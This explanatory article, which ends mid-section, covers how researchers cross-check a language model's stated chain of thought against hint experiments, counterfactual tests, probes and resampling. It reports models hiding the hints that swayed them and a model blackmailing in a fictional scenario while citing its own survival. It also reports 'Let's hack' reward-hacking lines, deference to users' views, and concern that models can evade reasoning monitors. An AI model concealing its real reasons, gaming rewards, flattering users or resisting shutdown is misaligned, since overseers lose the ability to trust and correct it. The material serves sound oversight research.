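# Cross-checking a language model's stated reasoning against probes and independent reasoning samples

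## What stated reasoning can leave out, and what a cross-check compares

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Developers have found that these models solve problems better if they write out intermediate steps before answering, and now train many of them to do so. This reasoning is called the model's chain of thought. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many people use it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers on the technique and estimated that 217 of them made a central claim that depends on the chain of thought being a true record of the model's computation.

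A language model's stated reasoning is often not a record of the computation that produced its answer. Cross-checking compares the stated reasoning with other evidence about that computation: the model's answers to altered questions, further samples of its reasoning, or the numbers it computes internally.

### How a model writes its reasoning

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token it takes in the whole text so far, question included, and runs it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position and hands it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations. From the last of them the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the procedure starts again on a text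 that is one token longer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Because the draw is random, the same question can yield a different chain of thought each time.

The loop makes the text part of the model's computation. One pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Later passes can reuse activations from earlier positions, but only in layers above the ones that produced them, and those activations hold nothing that the model could not recompute from the text. A result computed in the upper layers can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series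 of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset.

The whiteboard comparison also explains why the text can mislead. The person writing may do several calculations and write down only the last, or use private abbreviations. Levy and colleagues describe a program that writes out the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), computing each from all the earlier ones. The program needs the 14 to compute the 42, but the list does not show the rule. A program that added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 when reading it back would work just as well, but an outsider would see the wrong numbers. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do, because they learn from human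 text first. Their claim is about current training methods, and other training could change how models use words.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway approximates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself. This explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have helped to produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so some parts of it can help to produce the answer while others only comment on it, and it is hard to tell which are which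 by reading.

### Why the match matters

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed three "translucent thoughts" hypotheses. The first is that the earliest systems able to automate all cognitive tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) will have language models at their core. The second is that an effective plan to defeat humanity takes more sequential steps than such a model can perform in a single pass, assuming it has fewer than 2,000 layers. The third is that the models will solve complex tasks by writing English text for themselves or other models to read. Roger gave the hypotheses a probability of around 20%, conditional on AGI before 2030. If they hold, a dangerous plan has to appear somewhere in writing, where overseers could find it. This helps overseers only if the text means what it appears to mean, and Roger counted information hidden in ordinary-looking text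 among the problems still to solve.

The second hypothesis depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that amount is growing. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend in pre-release tests of models.

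### Faithfulness, and usefulness for monitoring

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: the steps matter. If someone can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and has no ulterior cause.
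- Completeness: the text discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the steps meet accepted standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness is the criterion that fits least well, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that they do not apply it strictly. They also do not require a model to write down every internal operation. A chain of thought meets their standard if it works as a correct, simplified causal model of the computation.

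A chain of thought's usefulness for monitoring is separate from its completeness and its connection to the answer. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second language model that reads the chain of thought for signs of problems such as a plan to cheat on a task. It can succeed on very incomplete text, because a single line such as "Let's hack", which Korbak and colleagues cite from real cases, is enough to raise an alarm. It can also fail on text that has a real connection to the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model look for security flaws in computer code. When they suppressed the direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that the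 stated step had some influence on the answer. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses using the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. It gave the right grade 42% of the time, whereas always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%.

The two properties therefore need different tests. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much the chain of thought helps someone predict the model's answer to a similar question, and monitorability by whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought alone that an intervention changed the answer.

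### The hint experiment

To catch an omission, a researcher has to know about an influence that should appear in the stated reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues planted one in 2023. In one version of their experiment, they reordered the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose a wrong answer because it fit the pattern, that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

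In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used more direct cues, called hints, which are added to a question and point to one answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, a press report on the work, quotes one hint that cites a Stanford professor and another that offers the answer through unauthorised access to a system. When the models used a hint to change their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more improper hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. Claude's chains of thought were also longer when they left the hint out, averaging 2,064 tokens against 1,439 when they mentioned it. The Decoder takes this as a sign of an effort to conceal the hint. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, because the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which tend to need longer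 reasoning.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are open to the public. The procedure asks each question once without a hint, which gives the answer $a_{base}$, and once with a hint towards a wrong option $a_{target}$, which gives $a_{hint}$. The hint counts as having influenced the model if $a_{hint} \neq a_{base}$ and $a_{hint} = a_{target}$. A judge model then reads the chains of thought from the influenced cases only, and

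$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. For hints that cite a professor, the overall rate was 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the 39% of the year before. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser criterion for acknowledgment and possible changes to the model account for the difference. The criterion alone can change the result substantially. On the same 10,276 influenced cases, one judge model classified 69.7% as acknowledging the hint, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three judges classified 82.6% that way. The figures of 25% and 39% therefore depend on the hints and judge used, and are not constants of the two models.

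Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an admission. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives its judge three labels: the text never refers to the hint, the text mentions the hint but no step depends on it, or at least one step uses the hint as a reason. A chain of thought gets the second label if it mentions the professor's opinion and then justifies the same option purely on the merits. That text is still unfaithful if the hint changed the answer.

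Low rates of mention in hint experiments show that models do not reliably report what influenced them, but they are much weaker evidence about plans that a model cannot carry out without writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. Following a hint is the second kind of task, because the hint is already in the prompt and available on every forward pass, so the model does not need to copy it into its written reasoning.

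### Four kinds of mismatch

The best-studied omission is of something that influenced the answer, as in the hint experiment. Models also omit influences when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* cites work (2026) by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Either chain of thought may look reasonable alone, but an honest comparison of X and Y cannot have produced both answers. A chain of thought can also omit whole steps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so it must have computed the 13 outside the text.

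A model may also keep deliberating in text after its answer is settled, which researchers call performative reasoning. Such text can mislead without containing a false statement, because it suggests that the question is still open. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes, small classifiers that read one piece of information from activations, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark where many questions need only recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The gap was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a model's decision to call an external tool could in some cases be detected before the first token of reasoning.

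Some of the reasons a model states have little effect on its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, with reasoning that includes lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When they regenerated the reasoning until such content was gone, the decision barely changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The self-preservation statements are therefore very weak evidence that self-preservation caused the blackmail.

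Lastly, an answer can contradict the reasoning that precedes it. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3-32B questions and then challenged it eight times in a row by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer, without ever giving new evidence. For one question, about where tonsillar tissue is found, the right option was C. After a bare "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its chain of thought and concluded C, but then answered D.

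To count such cases, they had a judge model read each chain of thought, without the question or the correct answer, and extract the option it reached. They then looked at first flips, where a correct answer first turned wrong. The reasoning still reached the correct option in 50.7% of 67 first flips on a set of general-knowledge questions and 50.0% of 40 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These samples are small, but the labels seem reliable. A second judge, GPT-4o, extracted the same option in 86 of 100 such cases, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. On arithmetic word problems, where the last line of reasoning is the answer, the share was lower, at 32% of 25 flips.

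With the model's thinking mode switched off, the share dropped to 12.8% and 14.6%, and Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the separate reasoning channel causes the split. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because thinking also reduced the flip rate, from 30.1% to 12.0% on the general-knowledge questions, so the two shares describe different sets of questions. Multiplying the flip rate by the share shows that correct reasoning came with a wrong answer at the first flip on about 6% of questions with thinking and 4% without. Thinking mostly removed the flips in which the reasoning had also gone wrong.

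Trying to fix the mismatch by regenerating the answer to match the reasoning made things worse. On the general-knowledge set, this did harm in 56% of the cases where it was applied and corrected the answer in 13%, apparently because reasoning written under pressure also contains the challenger's option. A contradiction between the reasoning and the answer is a good sign of a problem, but it does not show which of the two to trust.

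### From text to prediction

In an invented example, a model is asked which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Saturn, (C) Jupiter or (D) Mars. The correct answer is Jupiter. Some prompts also include the hint "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", in the wording that Macar and colleagues used. The model answers B in 15 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it (illustrative numbers). In a typical chain of thought with the hint, the model reasons that the giant planets spin fastest, that fast spin flattens a planet at the poles, and that Saturn is the most flattened, so the answer is B. The premises are true, but the conclusion is false, and the model never mentions the professor. This is motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for a hinted answer it would not otherwise have given, without acknowledging the hint.

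Repeated runs matter because a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. Macar and colleagues asked each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept only the questions where the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. In the Saturn case, the professor's hint accounts for roughly 45 of the 60 B answers given with it, and the model would have given the rest anyway. The answers alone don't show which 45 were due to the hint.

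A text written to justify B would look the same as one that reasoned its way to B, so closer reading can't show whether Saturn's shape produced the answer. Each cross-check instead uses the text to predict something the text does not control, then tests that prediction. If the flattening argument produced the answer, the model should still say B when the mention of the professor is removed, and it should switch to Jupiter if the question is changed to say that Jupiter is the more flattened planet. Rollouts, which are sampled continuations run to a final answer, should end in B less often when the sentence about flattening is removed. And if the model is still comparing planets in its first sentence, a probe should not already find B there.

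In their study of security reasoning, Li, Ma and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to detect whether a given reasoning step was present. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but simple classifiers that saw only the words did about as well. The researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own reasoning, so the probes may have picked up nothing beyond the text itself.

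Failing a check is also more conclusive than passing one. If removing the professor reduces the number of runs that answer B from 60 to 15, the stated argument cannot fully explain the answer. If changing the planets' shapes changes the answer to Jupiter, shape plays a part, but the professor may too.

Which predictions anyone can test depends on access to the model.

| Check | Evidence to compare with the text | Access needed |
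|---|---|---|
| Asking again without the hint | The answer once the cue is gone | Answers only |
| Simulation test | Answers to changed versions of the question | Answers, plus a stated explanation |
| Resampling | Final answers of many rollouts from one point | The raw chain of thought, and a way to restart the model partway through it |
| Probe | Information about the answer in the activations | Weights, plus labelled examples for training |
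| Activation verbalizer (a model trained to describe another model's activations) | A description of the activations in sentences | Weights, plus the trained describing model |

Some providers release only a summary of the chain of thought, and Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a summary may drop hedges and changes of direction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final answer can leave out even more. In a keyword count across the 12 models, Young found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero, so a check of that model's final answers alone would have missed every acknowledgment in its raw reasoning.

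## Testing whether the stated reasons predict behaviour on changed inputs

A model's reason for one answer usually has implications for its answers to changed questions, as the flattening argument for Saturn did. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict those answers. The changed questions are called counterfactual inputs, and the observer, a person or another model, is called the simulator.

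### The procedure

1. Ask the model the original question $x$, and record its answer $y$ and its explanation $e$. The explanation can be the chain of thought or a justification that the model writes after answering.
2. Write one or more counterfactual inputs $x_{cf}$.
3. Show the simulator the original question, the answer and a counterfactual input, and ask what the model will answer. Then add the explanation and ask again.
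4. Run the model on the counterfactual input and record its actual answer $y_{cf}$.
5. Score both predictions against $y_{cf}$, and average over many questions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{cf} = P(x, y, x_{cf}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{cf} = P(x, y, e, x_{cf})$$

where $P$ is the simulator. The two differ only in $e$, so a difference in accuracy measures what the explanation contributed.

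For the Saturn question, the test might come out like this (illustrative answers):

| Change to the question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the professor | Saturn | Jupiter |
| The professor favours Mars | Saturn | Mars |
| Jupiter is flatter than Saturn | Jupiter | Jupiter |

The explanation correctly predicts one of the three answers. A simulator that has not read the explanation can still see the professor's opinion in the original question, and may guess that the model followed that opinion. That guess would be more accurate on the first two rows, so the explanation would have lowered the simulator's accuracy.

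### Convincing explanations that do not predict

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that it is not hard to find there.

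They scored explanations on two measures. For each explanation $e$, a language model writes a set of related questions, and the simulator discards those for which the explanation implies no answer. For the remaining set $C^*$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C^*$$

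Here $h_e(x')$ is the answer the simulator infers for question $x'$, $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual answer, and $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions, such as the share of words they have in common. Precision is therefore the fraction of correct predictions. Generality is higher for "humans do not consume meat" than for "Muslims do not consume pork" because the broader claim applies to a wider variety of questions.

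People disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues told their annotators to count a prediction only if the explanation, combined with common knowledge, entails it. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, since pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about chopsticks, so the annotators would discard a question about whether pigs can use them.

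On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers made the model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Precision was almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found an explanation (a correlation of 0.012). Careless ratings do not explain this, because different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model on human approval may not make its explanations any more predictive.

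### Subtracting what the simulator already knows

An explanation can score high on precision because the simulator could have predicted the outputs without it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as simulators to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They chose test items so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators that had seen only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

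One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means from the explanations. But Poché and colleagues showed that an "explanation" consisting only of the class's real name then beat every genuine method they tried, because it revealed what the label meant without describing the classifier. Their simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so stronger simulators may use explanations better.

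Measuring accuracy with and without the explanation removes the credit for what the simulator knew anyway. The difference is still hard to compare across tests, because a simulator that starts at 95% can gain at most five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide it by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

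$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the simulator's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. Without the explanation, the simulator was wrong on 30% of the questions, and the explanation removed roughly a quarter of those errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also eight points, but the gain is 0.80. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it lowered accuracy. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy without the explanation is close to 1, because a few different answers can then change it a lot.

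### Choosing the counterfactual inputs

The result depends heavily on which changed questions the researcher picks. Mayne and colleagues identify three ways to pick badly:

- The change is too small. Most earlier tests altered one concept at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures how several factors work together.
- The change is incoherent. Inserting random words, or letting a language model edit freely, can produce questions that nobody would ask. When they applied one published method to breast cancer cases, it produced medically inconsistent patients.
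- The change is too distant. The simulator then has to guess what the model knows, as well as how it reasons.

They illustrate the last fault with an example from Chen and colleagues. A model's explanation states that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but the simulator also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A wrong prediction might mean only that the simulator and the model assign the bill different weights.

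Mayne and colleagues take their counterfactuals from existing tables of records, such as patients or employees, instead of writing them. They turn each row into a question. The counterfactual for one patient is another row from the same table that differs in at most two features, for example age and type of chest pain. Every case is therefore realistic. However, the main test covers only questions with two possible answers about things that fit in a table, although they also show how to adapt it to a set of ordinary questions about social bias.

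*Would this change your answer?* starts instead from odd behaviour in real conversations. A model generates 30 responses to each prompt, a second model flags unexpected behaviour, and an investigating agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B claimed that a short function, randomNum(max, min), returns values from 2 to 9 when called as randomNum(10, 2). The correct range is 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

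This method also needs rules for deciding whether an edit changed the behaviour. The researchers count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifts by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the shift is at most 15. They exclude edits that fall in between, as well as cases where trivial rewording changes the output for no apparent reason. This makes the labels cleaner but limits the test to behaviour with a fairly clear cause in the prompt.

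### What the explanations of 18 models predicted

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as simulators. Explanations improved the simulators' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%. Results were similar when the simulators read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

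Part of the remaining error comes from the tested models' own inconsistency. In the Saturn example, suppose the model gives its most common answer to the hinted question in only 60 of 100 runs. Even a perfect simulator would then mispredict about 40% of single answers. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by sampling many answers to each counterfactual question. Both models had an NSG below half the highest possible value, with Qwen3-32B at 35.6% against a maximum of 77.8% and Gemma-3-27B at 34.9% against a maximum of 91.0%.

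The averages also hide explanations that led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. These made up between about 5% and 15% of explanations, with the highest rate for the smallest models and a rate of around 7% for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma where a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve, killing the four men again. The stated principle implies continuing both times, while a preference for saving the women fits both answers. Each answer came from a single run, so chance could explain one such reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

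The wider data suggest that hiding a social bias, as in this case, is not typical. Mayne and colleagues checked which changes made a badly misleading explanation more likely. For predictions of income, changing education or occupation raised the risk, while changing race, sex or age made little difference. In the moral dilemmas, changing social values raised it by only about 10%. Models seem to have more trouble describing how they use complicated, relevant information than admitting that they used a forbidden factor, at least on questions where they have no obvious reason to hide anything.

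### Prediction without the mechanism

A high score shows that an explanation contains information about how the model will answer similar questions, but the model may still have reached its answer in a different way. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition describes carrying the 1, while the model actually uses parallel pathways. The explanation would still pass this test, because both methods give the same totals whenever the model adds correctly, so anyone who believed it could predict the model's answers to other short sums.

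Justifications written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it, yet Chen and colleagues found them about as precise as chains of thought. For GPT-4 on StrategyQA, precision was 83.9% for the justifications and 81.1% for chains of thought. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, the figures were 91.5% and 93.0%.

For a more direct comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The outside model could not see the tested model's computation, so it could only offer a plausible reason for the answer. Self-explanations scored higher on NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger.

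Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, or information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is statistically clear but small. It was largest for the GPT-5 family, where NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with outside explanations. Across the five families, outside explanations gave 88% to 95% of the gain from self-explanations. Any competent model that sees the question and the answer can therefore provide most of what helps the simulator.

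A different experiment found no such advantage. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training, as it should have if it had private knowledge of its own workings. This weakens the case for a general claim of self-knowledge, but it does not refute the finding about written explanations from larger models, because these were small models answering yes or no.

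### Open-ended answers

Most of these tests use questions with a few fixed answers. When the task is to summarise an article, no explanation lets a reader predict the exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore check only whether the right information appears. They split an explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes". The test applies to a new article if it contains everything the units refer to. Precision is the share of units that the new summary reflects.

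For medical advice, the units are patient details, such as frequent sneezing, and recommended actions. The patient details in the explanation determine whether a new case is comparable, and if it is, the simulator predicts the same recommended actions. In the human evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe skills better than they describe the use of stored knowledge. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the model that split the explanations into units did so correctly 96% of the time for news and 57% for medicine. The test can detect compliance, since precision reached 1.00 when the researchers gave the model its original explanation to follow. But the high score for summaries doesn't necessarily show that the model can describe its own behaviour,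 because almost any summary includes the key event, and this test has no comparison without the explanation.

### Tests with people

Most of these studies use language models as simulators because people are slow and expensive. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models as simulators in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 human participants saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. They then read GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

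The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that make people much more confident but barely more accurate could do harm in practice. Some participants first predicted correctly, then switched to a wrong answer because of a convincing detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the follow-up.

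Language models gained far more from explanations in the same study. Averaged over explanations from three models, the weaker simulator improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger, which already predicted fairly well from the answer alone, by about 15. On questions that people also answered, the model simulator agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human simulators on StrategyQA about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but Hong and Roth's result suggests this does not hold for every set-up. A gain measured with model simulators is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps a human reader.

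Explanations had one clear benefit for the model simulators. The simulators tended to predict that the tested model would repeat its original answer, and they did so less often after reading the explanation, especially when the original answer was wrong. The effect of explanations also varied with the type of follow-up question. With explanations, human participants' accuracy rose by six points on questions with added context and fell by two on questions written by GPT-3.5. With 100 predictions per type, those differences amount to only a few answers, so the ranking of question types is uncertain.

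### Training models to give predictive reasons

A score for explanations can also be used to train a model. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when a simulator can use its chain of thought to predict the model's answer to a changed question. In the main version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question is the same one without the cue. Each question has two options, so if the model changes its answer, it switches either to the option the cue suggests or away from it.

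The simulator predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual twice, once from the original answer alone and once with the chain of thought as well. If only the prediction with the chain of thought is right, the reasoning helped. If only the other prediction is right, the reasoning misled. When a chain of thought fails to support a correct prediction, the model rewrites it to admit the cue's influence, and the procedure allows up to ten attempts until the simulator succeeds. The faithful text becomes a positive example and the unfaithful one a negative example. Training then minimises

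$$L = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\left(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right)$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the good and bad chains of thought, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are their answers, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives them. The weight $R$ depends on how much the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, $\lambda = 0.4$ sets the strength of the negative examples, and $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The reward is neutral about whether the model should follow the professor. A model scores well if it admits the influence when there was one and does not invent it when there was none.

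In this version the simulator works as a chain-of-thought monitor that detects the influence of cues. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of such a monitor, because cues often change only a minority of answers. Hase and Potts use the G-mean, which combines recall, the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches, with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of uninfluenced cases that it wrongly flags:

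$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

Suppose a hint changed the answer in 20 of 100 runs, and a monitor flagged 12 of those 20 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. Its recall is 0.6 and its false positive rate is 0.1, so its G-mean is √(0.6 × (1 − 0.1)), or about 0.73. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 80 of the 100 runs, but its G-mean would be zero.

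Hase and Potts report that the monitor improved by 35 points overall on cues. On the four datasets in their main experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with under 3% false positives. Asking the models for more honest or more thorough reasoning helped much less. Training mostly didn't change the models' answers, so the monitor improved because the chains of thought disclosed more.

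One test question asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but justified answering "no" by saying the act was minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered "no". The model was still just as deferential, but readers could now see the deference in its stated reasoning.

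Results were much weaker on generic counterfactuals, which a language model writes by making changes such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the simulator and the tested model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by solving the problem itself. Simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict without the chain of thought.

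*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to understand that result by treating a faithful chain of thought as one form of self-consistency, in which a model's description of itself matches its behaviour. Training can improve the match by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to fit it. It can also produce useless solutions, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict anything, so the paper recommends combining consistency training with ordinary objectives such as helpfulness. A higher score after training could come from any of these changes, and the model may also have learned to satisfy that particular simulator.

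What a model learns from cues may not carry over to other questions. Hase and Potts found that training worked on new persuading cues and new datasets, but they saw no transfer between cues and generic counterfactuals. More varied training data may help. *Would this change your answer?* trained two models on thousands of edits to real prompts, with no hint questions among them, and both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. However, this prediction was a yes/no question put to the model afterwards. The same study had mixed results when it trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

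Hase and Potts's training also largely failed on cues that argue against an option, such as an answer marked with the comment "# INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as persuading cues did (18% of cases versus 22%). Training raised the monitor's G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is negation, which language models handled badly in earlier studies. A model that has learned to mention "a professor thinks the answer is B" may therefore still leave out "a professor thinks the answer is not C".

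## Resampling the reasoning to see which stated steps matter

Resampling runs the reasoning again on the same question, whereas a counterfactual input changes the question. Because generation is random, each chain of thought is one draw from a distribution. *Global CoT analysis* describes a prompt on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested in about half of 150 rollouts. Anyone who read only one rollout would have concluded either that the prompt makes the model suspicious or that it doesn't.

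One way to resample is to draw fresh samples from the prompt and see whether the same answer comes with the same reasons. Another is to keep a chain of thought up to a chosen sentence and let the model continue from there many times. The second method changes the reasoning itself, so it can also show whether the chosen sentence affects the answer.

### Fresh samples from the same prompt

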